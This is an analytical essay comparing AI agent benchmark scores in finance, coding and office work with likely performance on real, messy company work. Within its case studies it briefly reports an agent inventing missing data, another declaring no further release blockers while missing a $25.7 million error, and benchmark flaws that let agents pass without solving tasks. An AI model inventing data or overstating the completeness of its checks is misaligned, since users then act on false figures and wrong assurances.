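The effects can also differ between agents. The numbers in the next table are invented. Agent X is better at working alone from clean data. Agent Y copes better with messy data, makes more use of old files and asks more useful questions.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark success | 60% | 52% |
| Data quality (*D*) | −12 | −6 |
| Templates and archives (*T*) | +4 | +9 |
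| Colleagues (*C*) | +2 | +7 |
| Confidentiality duties (*K*) | −6 | −4 |
| Acceptance standards (*A*) | −10 | −10 |
| Interactions (*I*) | −2 | +1 |
| Live success | 36% | 49% |

Agent X leads by 8 points on the benchmark, but Agent Y leads by 13 points in live work. The stricter acceptance standard doesn't contribute to this reversal, because it lowers both agents' scores by 10 points. The other effects together shift the gap by 21 points towards Agent Y, which turns its 8-point deficit into a 13-point lead.

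A ranking stays correct as long as the difference between the two agents' total effects is too small to cancel the gap between their benchmark scores. If Agent Y had the same effects as Agent X, it would succeed 28% of the time in live work. Agent X would still lead by 8 points, even though both benchmark scores would be 24 points too high. A bank could then use the scores to choose the better agent, but it could make a serious mistake if it used them to decide whether either agent was good enough.

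BankerToolBench's results show that a ranking can depend on the type of work. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 overall and on financial modelling (57.5 to 49.0), but Claude Opus 4.6 led on client and marketing materials (60.3 to 58.8). For a team that did only these two types of work, Claude Opus 4.6 would come out ahead only if client and marketing materials made up more than 85% of the total. The overall ranking would therefore hold under most changes in the mix, and Claude Opus 4.6's 1.5-point lead on 27 tasks could be due to chance.

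Rankings can change much more between different test settings. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, compared results on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with those on a new test of routine work with files and databases. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, Qwen3 14B scored 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 18%. On the new test, Qwen3 14B scored 58.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.6%. Part of the reason was that Qwen3 14B succeeded only once in 720 attempts at three tasks involving data tables, while Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 387 times. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company that made the new test, and the models are now old. The comparison covers two benchmarks and no live work, but it shows that a change of setting can affect two models very differently.

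An omission is less likely to undermine a conclusion about which of two models is better when the gap between their scores is large. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to compare pairs of deliverables without telling them which model had made each one. GPT-5.4 scored far above Grok 4 on the benchmark (58.1 against 31.4), and when bankers preferred one of the two, their preference matched the order of the scores 97.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were five points apart, preferences matched 75.9% of the time. The bankers were judging work done under benchmark conditions, so these results are evidence about the scoring, not about whether the rankings would hold in real professional work. Still, unmeasured effects would have to be much larger to reverse a 27-point lead than a five-point lead.

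### Omissions and defects

Some benchmarks give misleading results even about their own tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such defects. Its two main criteria are task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the grader indicates success. The checklist also covers how benchmark developers report their results.

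When the researchers applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, the benchmark of graphics-chip code, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests tried too few kinds of input. Defects can also affect rankings. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that weak tests put 24% of the top 50 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, in the wrong position.

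Defects like these undermine the conclusion at the scoring step, and makers can often repair them without changing what the benchmark covers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The missing check in APEX-SWE, another such defect, took one extra line of test code to fix. Changes to test code cannot make up for the absence of a bank's deal archive.

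Lau et al. report that BankerToolBench meets every relevant item on the checklist. This is a good reason to trust its scores as a measure of performance on its own tasks, but it does not address the missing templates and colleagues. The checklist also recommends a frozen test environment, so a benchmark can become less realistic by following good practice.

Which omissions matter also depends on who uses the results. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked what a public authority would need to know before adopting an agent. They concluded that a benchmark should link tasks into a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report both cost and fairness, meaning how well the agent serves different groups of people. They checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found no benchmark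 that met all these criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one paper reported both.

A language model did most of the labelling, and its reliability varied by criterion. Its agreement with human experts on whether a benchmark tested a connected process was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 between the experts themselves. It was also stricter than the experts about what counted as public-sector work, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main finding is still fairly secure, because the model agreed well with the experts on cost (1.00) and fairness (0.79), and those two criteria alone ruled out all but one paper.

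A benefits office cannot ignore a missing fairness measure, because it has a legal duty to treat applicants equally, but a researcher who wants to know which of two models plans better often can. Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat each missing criterion as a limit on where a benchmark's results apply.

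## Does clean, public data make the work easier than it is?

BankerToolBench's standardised sources are fairly clean and mostly public. Clean data saves an agent the work of finding sources, reconciling them and checking whether they are reliable. Public data may have been part of an AI model's training, so the model may have memorised some of the answer. A client's confidential files offer neither advantage, so if an agent scores lower in live work, it is hard to tell whether the cause is messier data or the lack of memorised answers.

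### Correct calculations from wrong inputs

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give agents the kind of files that accumulate during a project. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) sets 21 banking and private equity tasks, with an average of 19 files of anonymised real data per task. The files include emails, chats, contracts and financial models, and some contradict one another. A professional needs an average of 27.1 hours per task. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the rubric criteria, but its lead over the next three was not statistically significant.

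*DAYJOB* has 80 finance tasks and 50 healthcare tasks. Its requests are as short as messages between colleagues, and the agent must work out the rest from about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance. Some files are irrelevant or out of date. In one folder, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25% in a later chat message. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both fields, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. If 90% of the criteria were enough, it would have passed 62.4% and 58.3%.

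In both benchmarks, agents often did the arithmetic correctly but started from the wrong figures. For example, in a finance task in *DAYJOB*, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund, and the agent has to say whether there is any reason not to send them today.

1. A screen from the data service Bloomberg shows the price of one share, Nerovexa, as 261.200 ZAr. The code ZAr means South African cents, so the price is 2.612 rand.
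2. An email contains a typed table of the same prices, which gives the currency as ZAR, the code for rand. Someone keyed the price into the accounting system by hand as 261.20 rand, 100 times too high.
3. The reports value the holding at this price. It is worth about $260,000 but appears as $26 million, an overstatement of about $25.7 million.
4. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol checked the prices against the firm's rules on which source to use. It found two prices that broke the rules and together understated the fund by $132,000. It recommended holding the reports back but added, "No other release blocker was identified."

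The agent had missed an error almost 200 times as large as the net error it found. If the firm had followed the agent's advice, it would have corrected two prices and sent the client a report that was still wrong by $25.7 million. The only direct sign of the mistake was a lower-case letter on the screen. A data platform that had already converted every price to dollars would have prevented this mistake.

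Other failures follow the same pattern. In a *DAYJOB* task about a furniture retailer, an agent running Grok 4.6 recommended borrowing to open a store because debt would be 2.66 times earnings, below the lender's limit of 3.00. But the sales forecasts it relied on had added customers' returns for five stores instead of subtracting them. With the returns subtracted, the loan would push debt above the limit. In a *DeepFinance* task on drug royalties, agents applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

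Agents also accept premises that the files contradict. In *DAYJOB*, a clinician's request describes a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness, about to go home with a steroid. The chart also records neck pain after heavy lifting and slightly slurred speech, which can be signs of a torn artery. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent noticed that the neck pain could have a vascular cause, but reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary," and found the discharge reasonable. An agent running a Grok model connected the symptoms to a possible torn artery from the same record and recommended an emergency evaluation.

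Agents sometimes find the decisive fact but don't use it. In one acquisition in *DeepFinance*, the buyer could choose the completion date. Waiting until April 2026 changed how the shareholders would divide the price, which lowered the required offer from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. The leading models missed this saving in every attempt, although in several they had noted the buyer's right to choose the date.

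These cases show that agents make serious mistakes with untidy files, but not how much the untidiness lowers their scores, because neither team also ran the tasks with clean files. The much older GPT-5.4 scored 58.1 on BankerToolBench, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 57.6% in *DeepFinance*, but the two benchmarks differ in more than the tidiness of their files. The *DeepFinance* tasks take a professional more than five times as long, and its graders also mark how the agent reached its conclusions. One wrong input can also make an agent fail many criteria, so Hahn and colleagues warn against counting each failed criterion as a separate reasoning error.

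Some models also make such errors more often than others. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company records, 12 agents each tried a question with conflicting amounts three times. Seven of the 36 answers were correct, six of them from agents running Claude Fable 5.1. This is a single question, but it suggests that some current models handle contradictions much better than others.

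### Misleading records

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a benchmark from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. It gives an agent an invented company with records spread over simulated email, spreadsheets and customer databases. A program checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. The designers added deliberate traps: irrelevant data, wrong entries with similar names, and company policies that override the obvious choice.

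In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a €120,000 deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team of its value in dollars. The customer database also contains Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The spreadsheet has an exchange rate of 1.10 from January 10 and one of 1.30 from January 25. The later rate is correct, so the deal is worth $156,000 rather than $132,000. An old row puts the customer in the wrong size category, and an agent that relied on it would notify the wrong team. The rules for choosing the team are in an email that the request doesn't mention by name.

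In April 2026 the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 1.5% of them, but it completed 97% of a set of tasks with simpler workflows, more explicit instructions and no added noise. The noise therefore explains only part of the difference.

Another test by Shepard and Salimans is more informative because it kept the tasks and their misleading records the same. They gave agents hints about which application functions to use and how to work out the values to enter, but not the values themselves. Even small models such as Haiku then completed about 80–100% of the tasks. The models could therefore do most of the individual steps, and had struggled mainly to work out where to look and what to do. However, the hints helped agents find the right software functions as well as the right records, so this test does not isolate the effect of data quality either.

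Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark. The best scores on Zapier's current leaderboard range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, uses a more lenient measure, the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a rule. It reported a top score of 48.6% in July, and Gemini 4 Neon has since reached 79.3% on its *AutomationBench-AA*.

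The low scores in April and the higher scores now don't measure how well agents cope with the disorder of a typical company. The designers made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, so the number of traps depends on what the models of early 2026 failed at, rather than on how often a real database contains, for example, three customers called Meridian.

### Old archives

Public documents can also be hard to use. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, contains 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins published over nearly a century. The archive has 89,000 pages, many of them scans, and later issues often revise figures from earlier ones. In March 2026, agents given the whole archive answered an average of 34.1% of the questions correctly.

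Databricks also ran one of the few direct tests of cleaner data, converting the documents into structured text and asking the same questions again. The agents' accuracy rose by an average of 16.1% relative to their earlier scores, or about five or six percentage points for an agent that started at 34.1%. More readable documents therefore helped, but most of the errors remained. Agents still had to find the right tables, notice revisions and calculate the answer.

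Newer models do better with a related archive. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 questions about 1,435 scanned Treasury volumes, the oldest from 1793. Ten agents had to find the right volume on a simulated cloud drive and read the scans with a text-recognition tool. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly in 64.8% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which came last, did so in 16.7%.

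The most common cause of failure was a misread digit. One question asks for the balance of an unemployment fund in 1945. On the scan, an 8 in the answer, $6,679,298,407.45, looks like a 6. The ten agents made 30 attempts, and 16 of them gave the figure with the 6. The page itself contains the means to correct the mistake, because receipts minus withdrawals give the right balance:

9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

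Eleven attempts got the answer right. The misread figure is only $2,000 too low, which would not matter in most reports on a $6.7 billion fund. But an agent that doesn't check a doubtful digit against the totals would be just as likely to miss a wrong first digit.

Poor scans also affected some agents much more than others. On the clearest scans, GPT-6.1 Sol was correct in 73% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 62%. On the blurriest scans, GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 25% while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 60%. A buyer who tested both agents on clear documents would have chosen the one that did far worse on poor ones. Some of this reversal may come from the questions, because the clear group had only 26 and the blurry group had a different 20. The difference is still large enough that ranking agents on clean data is a risky way to predict how they will handle old paper records.

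### Public and company code

The best evidence on public data comes from software, where researchers can compare published code with code that companies kept private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes 731 tasks from 11 public code repositories (collections of a project's files and their history) and 276 from 18 private repositories bought from start-ups. An agent has to fix a fault or add a feature so that the code passes a set of tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each set that the same models solved.

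| Model | Public code, $2 limit per task | Public code, main results | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9 | 41.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3 | not reported | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | not reported | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | not reported | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | not reported | 3.6 |

Every model did worse on company code, but the size of the gap depends on which public results are used for comparison. For GPT-5 at high effort, the gap is 10 points using the public results with the spending limit and 26 points using those without it. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the limit applied to the company code. The models' order also changes, with GPT-5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on public code but behind it on company code by only about six tasks.

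Memorisation could explain part of the gap, since no model should have seen the start-ups' code in training. But the code from the 18 start-ups could easily be harder than that from the 11 open projects for reasons unrelated to training. Even within the public set, some models solved more than half of the tasks in certain repositories, while every model solved fewer than 10% in others. Results also varied by programming language, and models did worse when a fix involved more files.

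Scores also depend on how fully the tasks are described. Removing the detailed requirements from the public tasks cut GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 8.4%, a larger drop than the gap between public and company code under the same spending limit. Even a modest difference in how well the two sets of tasks were described could therefore distort the comparison.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the request never mentions, while others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The audit does not cover the company code, so it does not show whether broken tasks widen or narrow the gap.

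The audit also reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that are too lenient explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered the published solution, but the audit doesn't establish which.

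Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, made a similar comparison for code review. They gave agents 1,000 proposed software changes from 98 public repositories and 800 from two repositories belonging to one large company, then checked whether the agents' five most important comments included a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the public code. On the company code, agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%.

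This study goes further than *SWE-Bench Pro* in looking for other causes. The company repositories had more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 in the public ones. In the public code, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, but only 22.8% were in the company code. To find the others, an agent had to know how the rest of the project worked. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference in visibility alone explains 20% of the performance gap. Repository size had no clear effect in the public code once they accounted for the size of the change.

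That leaves 80% of the gap unexplained, and memorisation is only one possible explanation. The company's code may also depend on business rules that its developers know but never write down. A developer who had worked there for years would know these rules without having memorised any of the code.

### How much do models remember?

When an agent does better on one set of repositories than another, the comparison cannot show whether it remembers the code or the tasks are easier. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead kept the same repositories and disguised them. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and reworded the bug reports. An agent that understands the code should still be able to fix the bug, but one that relies on remembering where the bug was will no longer recognise the place.

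Before doing this, they tested what the models already knew about SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from popular public projects. They gave each model only the task's identifier and fragments of the bug report, with no access to the code. For more than 65% of the tasks, the model produced specific details that were not in the prompt, such as the name of the file that needed fixing. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

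The disguise lowered the scores of all four models. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. The largest drop, 14.4 points, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the researchers tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Changing the names in the code caused most of the decline, while rewording the bug report made almost no difference. This suggests that the models relied more on familiar names in the code than on the wording of the problem. In one task, an agent needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to produce the same fix in the disguised version.

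The new names might also have made the code harder to understand. For example, "QuerySet", a set of database queries, became "LedgerSuite", which tells a reader less about what the code does. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than the small model GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, while its score on the older tasks had dropped from 46.8% to 35.6% when they were disguised.

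This is good evidence that memory caused much of the drop, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. Losing the same proportion as on the older tasks would have lowered that by four or five, so chance could have hidden a real effect. The test also used only one model, and larger models may remember more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to rebuild public software from a description and measures how many sequences of 12 code tokens (words and symbols) in an agent's program also occur in the original. The signs of memorisation were strongest for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8.

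Memory probably helps less in BankerToolBench than in these coding tests. In SWE-bench, the project's developers had published the solution itself. Raytheon's accounts may have been in a model's training data, but a banker created the finished merger model specifically for the benchmark. Numbers in public documents are also much harder to recall than well-known code. Without access to the archive, the models in *OfficeQA Pro* answered fewer than 5% of the questions, although the Treasury had published all the bulletins. The risk of recall grows if a benchmark's tasks and solutions end up in later training data, which is one reason some makers keep their test tasks private.

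### Is public data already untidy?

Lau and colleagues can reasonably answer the charge that BankerToolBench is too clean, since they kept the gaps and inconsistencies of real public data. Agents also had trouble with the Treasury archives, which anyone can read, and this supports their answer. Public sources can also mislead. In one of the code reviews by Yang and colleagues, every model approved a faulty line in the public testing tool Selenium because the comment beside it and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do.

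However, filings have different problems from *DAYJOB*'s fund reports. Companies prepare annual accounts under common rules and auditors check them, but nobody had checked the hand-typed price of Nerovexa. An analyst working from filings mainly has to make figures comparable. With a client's internal files, the analyst also has to check whether the figures are true, who supplied them and whether a later email has replaced them.

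Even the untidy benchmarks are easier than live work in one respect, which is that reviewers of *DAYJOB* and *DeepFinance*, like those of BankerToolBench, checked that the files were sufficient for each task. An agent can therefore assume that the files contain what it needs. In a live deal, a necessary contract may not have arrived, and the right response may be to stop and ask for it.

Private data can also make work easier. A data room may contain the management forecast that an outsider would have to estimate. In BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped looking for data or invented it, and a fuller set of files might have prevented some of those failures. Moving from public to private data would probably lower most agents' performance, but not necessarily on every task.

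### How far does the evidence isolate data quality?

Only two of these experiments changed the data and kept the tasks the same. Cleaner documents raised accuracy in *OfficeQA Pro* by about a sixth, and disguised code lowered scores by 6 to 14 points. The document test measures the effect of readability, but not of contradictions or false figures. The code test measures the effect of memorisation in a field where the answers were public. Neither result can be used to estimate how many points scores would change on a merger model.

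A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could take the fund reports from *DAYJOB* and make a second version in which the Nerovexa price is correct, with the same files, request and remaining criteria. If an agent did worse on those criteria with the false price, the error would have affected the rest of its work; if it did equally well in both versions, the harm would have been limited to the error it missed. To measure how much agents rely on memory, researchers could replace well-known companies with invented ones that have the same accounts.

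Without such tests, the size of *D*, the effect of messier data on an agent's success in live work, remains unknown for banking. The failures in *DeepFinance* and *DAYJOB* are strong evidence that agents need to check their inputs better, and a bank would have good reason to test any agent on its own untidy files. But these failures do not justify subtracting a fixed number of points from a BankerToolBench score, especially as the Treasury scans suggest that the right deduction could be close to zero for one agent and very large for another.

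## How much do templates, house conventions and internal archives change performance?

Templates and past work should usually help an agent, so leaving them out may make BankerToolBench's scores too low. The size of the effect depends on what a template contains and whether the agent receives the right one or has to look for it.

### What a valuation workbook contains

A discounted cash flow (DCF) model estimates what a company is worth from the cash it will probably produce, giving less weight to cash from later years. DCF models are the most common type of task in BankerToolBench, making up 18 of its 100 tasks. A bank's standard workbook might have separate sheets for assumptions, past accounts, the forecast, the discount rate and the valuation. Each sheet takes figures from earlier ones, so the sheets follow the order of the work. The formulas and error checks are already in place.

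The workbook can also contain the bank's usual assumptions. Most DCF models forecast cash flows for a limited number of years and then add a terminal value for all the years after that:

Terminal value = *F* × (1 + *g*) / (*r* − *g*)

Here *F* is the cash flow in the last forecast year, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate after the forecast ends. If *F* is $100 million and *r* is 9%, a growth rate of 2% gives a terminal value of $1,457 million, and 3% gives $1,717 million, which is 18% more. Many analysts would accept either rate. But if the bank's rule is 2%, a vice president will send back a model that uses 3%. Nobody can learn that rule from public filings.

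Conventions also differ between industries. According to Lau and colleagues, bankers often value software companies by revenue, drug companies by the risk-adjusted value of products in development, and property companies by net assets per share. A template for the right industry already contains the right method. Without one, the GPT-5.4 agent sometimes applied price-to-earnings ratios to loss-making companies, which gives a meaningless result.

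Even experienced bankers can be inconsistent without templates. When Lau and colleagues first asked committees of bankers to write grading rubrics, the committees struggled to agree, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. The researchers then gave them ready-made criteria for each type of task, so they only had to fill in key values such as a company's debt. The bankers who set the standard for the agents' work therefore had a kind of help that the agents lacked.

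A template can also spare an agent technical work unrelated to finance. In one task, the GPT-5.4 agent had to make a one-page slide about the video-call company Zoom. It wrote a 550-line program to draw the page, but the program crashed because it used a table-border command that did not exist. The agent deleted the line and delivered a table without proper borders, and the slide scored 11 out of 100. If it had started from the bank's own slide, it could have typed the figures into a finished table.

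Some of BankerToolBench's results fit this explanation. Three of its tasks supplied a PowerPoint file, and all nine models scored 10 to 25 points higher on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. Three tasks are too few to establish a cause, though. They may have been easier for other reasons, and the files may have helped by supplying facts rather than a format.

A workbook with formulas already in place might help some models more than others. Most of the key values in Claude Opus 4.6's spreadsheets were typed-in numbers instead of formulas. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, this model had the best score for client readiness but scored 47 for technical correctness, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4. Such a workbook might remove Claude Opus 4.6's main weakness and let it catch up, but the model might also type over the formulas. Only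 a test with a real template could show which would happen.

### Conventions added to the prompt

Lau and colleagues suspected that agents did badly partly because they did not know how bankers work. To test this, they asked the bankers who had written the tasks to add two layers of text to their requests. The first was domain knowledge that an experienced banker would have, such as definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning. The second was guidance on the expected layout, labels and structure of the files. The researchers ran several models three times at each stage, and both layers raised scores significantly.

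This is good evidence that agents can use such guidance when they have it, but weaker evidence about real templates. A real template might help less, because the bankers wrote the extra text for one particular task and knew its rubric. A bank writes its template before anyone knows what the next deal will look like, so it will fit less well. A real template might also help more, because the agents received only text and had to build every formula themselves, whereas a workbook would have supplied many of them.

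The formatting layer may also have raised scores more than it improved the work. In the sample that Lau and colleagues used to check the automatic judge, 34% of the criteria concerned presentation and readiness for clients. An agent that knows the expected layout has a direct advantage on many of these criteria, even if its valuation is no better. It would have the same advantage in a bank, where reviewers also expect a certain layout, but only if it had that bank's layout.

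Lau and colleagues conclude that models could improve with more training on banking data. That seems likely for knowledge shared across the industry, such as when a price-to-earnings ratio makes sense. Such training is much less likely to help with a bank's private rules, which a model would have to learn from the bank itself.

They also suggest that the models may already be somewhat useful to bankers who are willing to write much more detailed requests than they would for a colleague. Writing down every convention for a single task could take up much of the time the agent saves, but a template has to be written only once and can be reused for every later deal.

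### The same tasks with and without expert instructions

Much more detailed results exist for skills, which are folders of reusable instructions for a type of task. Every skill has a text file that explains the procedure, and it may also include templates, worked examples and small programs. This makes a skill similar to a bank's standard workbook and its accompanying notes.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. Each agent tried every task three times with the skills and three times without them, in a fresh container each time, and a program checked the results. The skills were written independently of the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that contained file names, numbers or commands specific to the solution, so they could not simply give away the answers. The request never mentioned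 the skills, so the agent had to notice them in its folder and decide to use them.

Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 improved, but by very different amounts. The table shows some of the results for one harness, OpenHands, and the last row gives the average for all 18 combinations.

| Model | Pass rate without skills (%) | Pass rate with skills (%) | Gain (points) |
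|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 combinations | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM 5.1 by 13 points without skills but trailed it by about four with them. The four-point gap could be due to chance, but the loss of a 13-point lead is hard to explain that way. A company with good written procedures that used an ordinary benchmark to choose between these two models could therefore have picked the one that gained less from them.

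The choice of harness can matter in the same way. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of attempts in OpenHands and 43.0% in Claude Code. With skills, it passed 53.1% in OpenHands and 61.2% in Claude Code. A test without written procedures would have shown almost no difference between the two harnesses.

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate without skills and still gained 15.8 points with them, so stronger models can benefit too. Newer models may have already learned more of the public procedures in these skills and so gain less from them, but they would still need instructions for anything an organisation keeps private.

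The nine finance and economics tasks had the lowest pass rate without skills, 19.1%, and skills raised it to 33.3%. For the 14 office tasks, the rate rose from 40.5% to 53.0%. Some single tasks gained much more, including an intrusion-detection task whose pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the most useful skills supplied details an agent could not easily guess, such as tested default settings, the quirks of a data source or the exact file format required. A bank's workbook supplies many such details.

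The average gain is probably higher than it would be for a random selection of work, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills also gave the agents more text to read, and the researchers did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have had any effect. Such text probably would not have helped much, but the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the procedures themselves.

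### Instructions that make results worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them, though the losses were small compared with the largest gains. The largest loss was 7.4 points, which occurred on two tasks, one about scheduling exams and the other about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Some skills prescribed a procedure far too elaborate for the task. Others led the agent to abandon a better method of its own, or to use specialist software that it could not get to work.

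Li and colleagues trace these failures to skills that described one correct procedure without explaining when to use it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes this information in its definition of a skill, which has four components: the conditions under which the skill applies, the procedure itself, a rule for when to stop, and a standard way to call it. Many office templates contain only the procedure. For example, a standard DCF workbook suits a manufacturer but not a bank, whose borrowing is part of its everyday business. An experienced analyst knows this without being told, but an agent might fill in the workbook for a bank anyway.

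More guidance is not always better either. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points on average and those with two or three 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Skills of standard length raised pass rates by 21.5 points, whereas the most comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. These figures compare different tasks, and those that needed long instructions may have been harder. Still, they give a bank little reason to expect an agent to benefit from its complete style manual.

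Agents cannot easily write the missing instructions themselves. In a separate test, three agents wrote their own skills and then attempted the tasks with only those skills. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any skills, while expert-written skills raised the same agents' rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agents failed to find the skills they had written, or put effort into writing them that was needed for the task. In other cases they followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong.

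The size of this loss is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of SkillsBench in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points, while expert-written ones raised it by 16.2. The benefit of expert instructions has therefore been much more stable across versions than the harm from self-written ones. Self-written skills did not help on average in either version. This is to be expected for house conventions, because an agent that does not know a bank's rule on growth rates cannot discover it by writing its own instructions.

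### The archive as a search problem

In SkillsBench, the relevant instructions are in the task's own folder, and agents usually find them. Most of the remaining failures happen after the agent has opened the instructions. The benchmark therefore measures the value of having the right document but provides little evidence of how hard it is to find. Finding it could be harder in a bank's archive, which might hold hundreds of merger models, including drafts, abandoned versions and deals under old tax rules.

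The Raytheon merger model shows what can go wrong. Before tax, the effects of the deal reduce the two companies' combined earnings by $1,437.9 million. The banker's solution recovers $199.0 million of this through a lower tax bill, which implies a tax rate of about 14%. Suppose that an agent instead reuses a workbook from 2016 with a fixed tax rate of 35%, the US federal rate at the time. The calculation then changes as follows:

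- The tax saving rises from $199.0 million to $503.3 million.
- Earnings per share after the deal rise from $5.56 to $5.73.
- The increase over Raytheon's own earnings per share goes from 14.5% to about 18%.

The balance sheet could still balance and every formula would work, but the old workbook would make the deal look better than it is. Its professional appearance might also make a reviewer less likely to check the tax rate. An agent starting from an empty file would at least have had to look for a rate.

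*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle large collections of files. The researchers built digital workspaces for five roles at an internet company, including a logistics manager, a software developer and a researcher. Together the workspaces contain 20,476 files of 74 types. The 388 tasks range from sorting files to writing reports that draw on several departments' documents. For each task, experts recorded which files the agent needed and how those files were related, for example whether one was a later version of another.

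The rubrics have about 19 criteria per task and cover some of the agent's decisions along the way as well as the final product. Tang and colleagues included these decisions because an agent can write a convincing summary from an outdated file. A judge that saw only the summary might not notice.

Across 27 combinations of model and harness, agents met an average of 43.3% of the criteria. The best combination, GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent harness, met about 60%, while people working with AI tools met 80.7%. Agents scored 57.6% on easy tasks and 40.5% on hard ones. They were weakest at understanding different file types and tracing how one version of a document had developed from another.

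Searching also takes time and money. An agent combining the MiniMax-M2.7 model with DeepAgent used an average of 58.1 rounds of interaction and about 610,000 tokens per task, but met only about 45% of the criteria. A bank analyst who knew the archive might go straight to the right folder.

These results show that agents struggle in large workspaces, but not how much of the difficulty comes from searching. Hard tasks may also need more complicated reasoning once the agent has found the files. The models tested are also older than today's best, but more recent ones still have trouble with large sets of internal rules. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, agents handle customer requests for a financial company and have to look up its procedures in a large collection of linked documents. The best model, Qwen3.8 Max, scores 51.3%, and the next two are within a point of it. Here too, an agent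 can fail by missing the right document or by misapplying the rules in it.

### Receiving a document and having to find it

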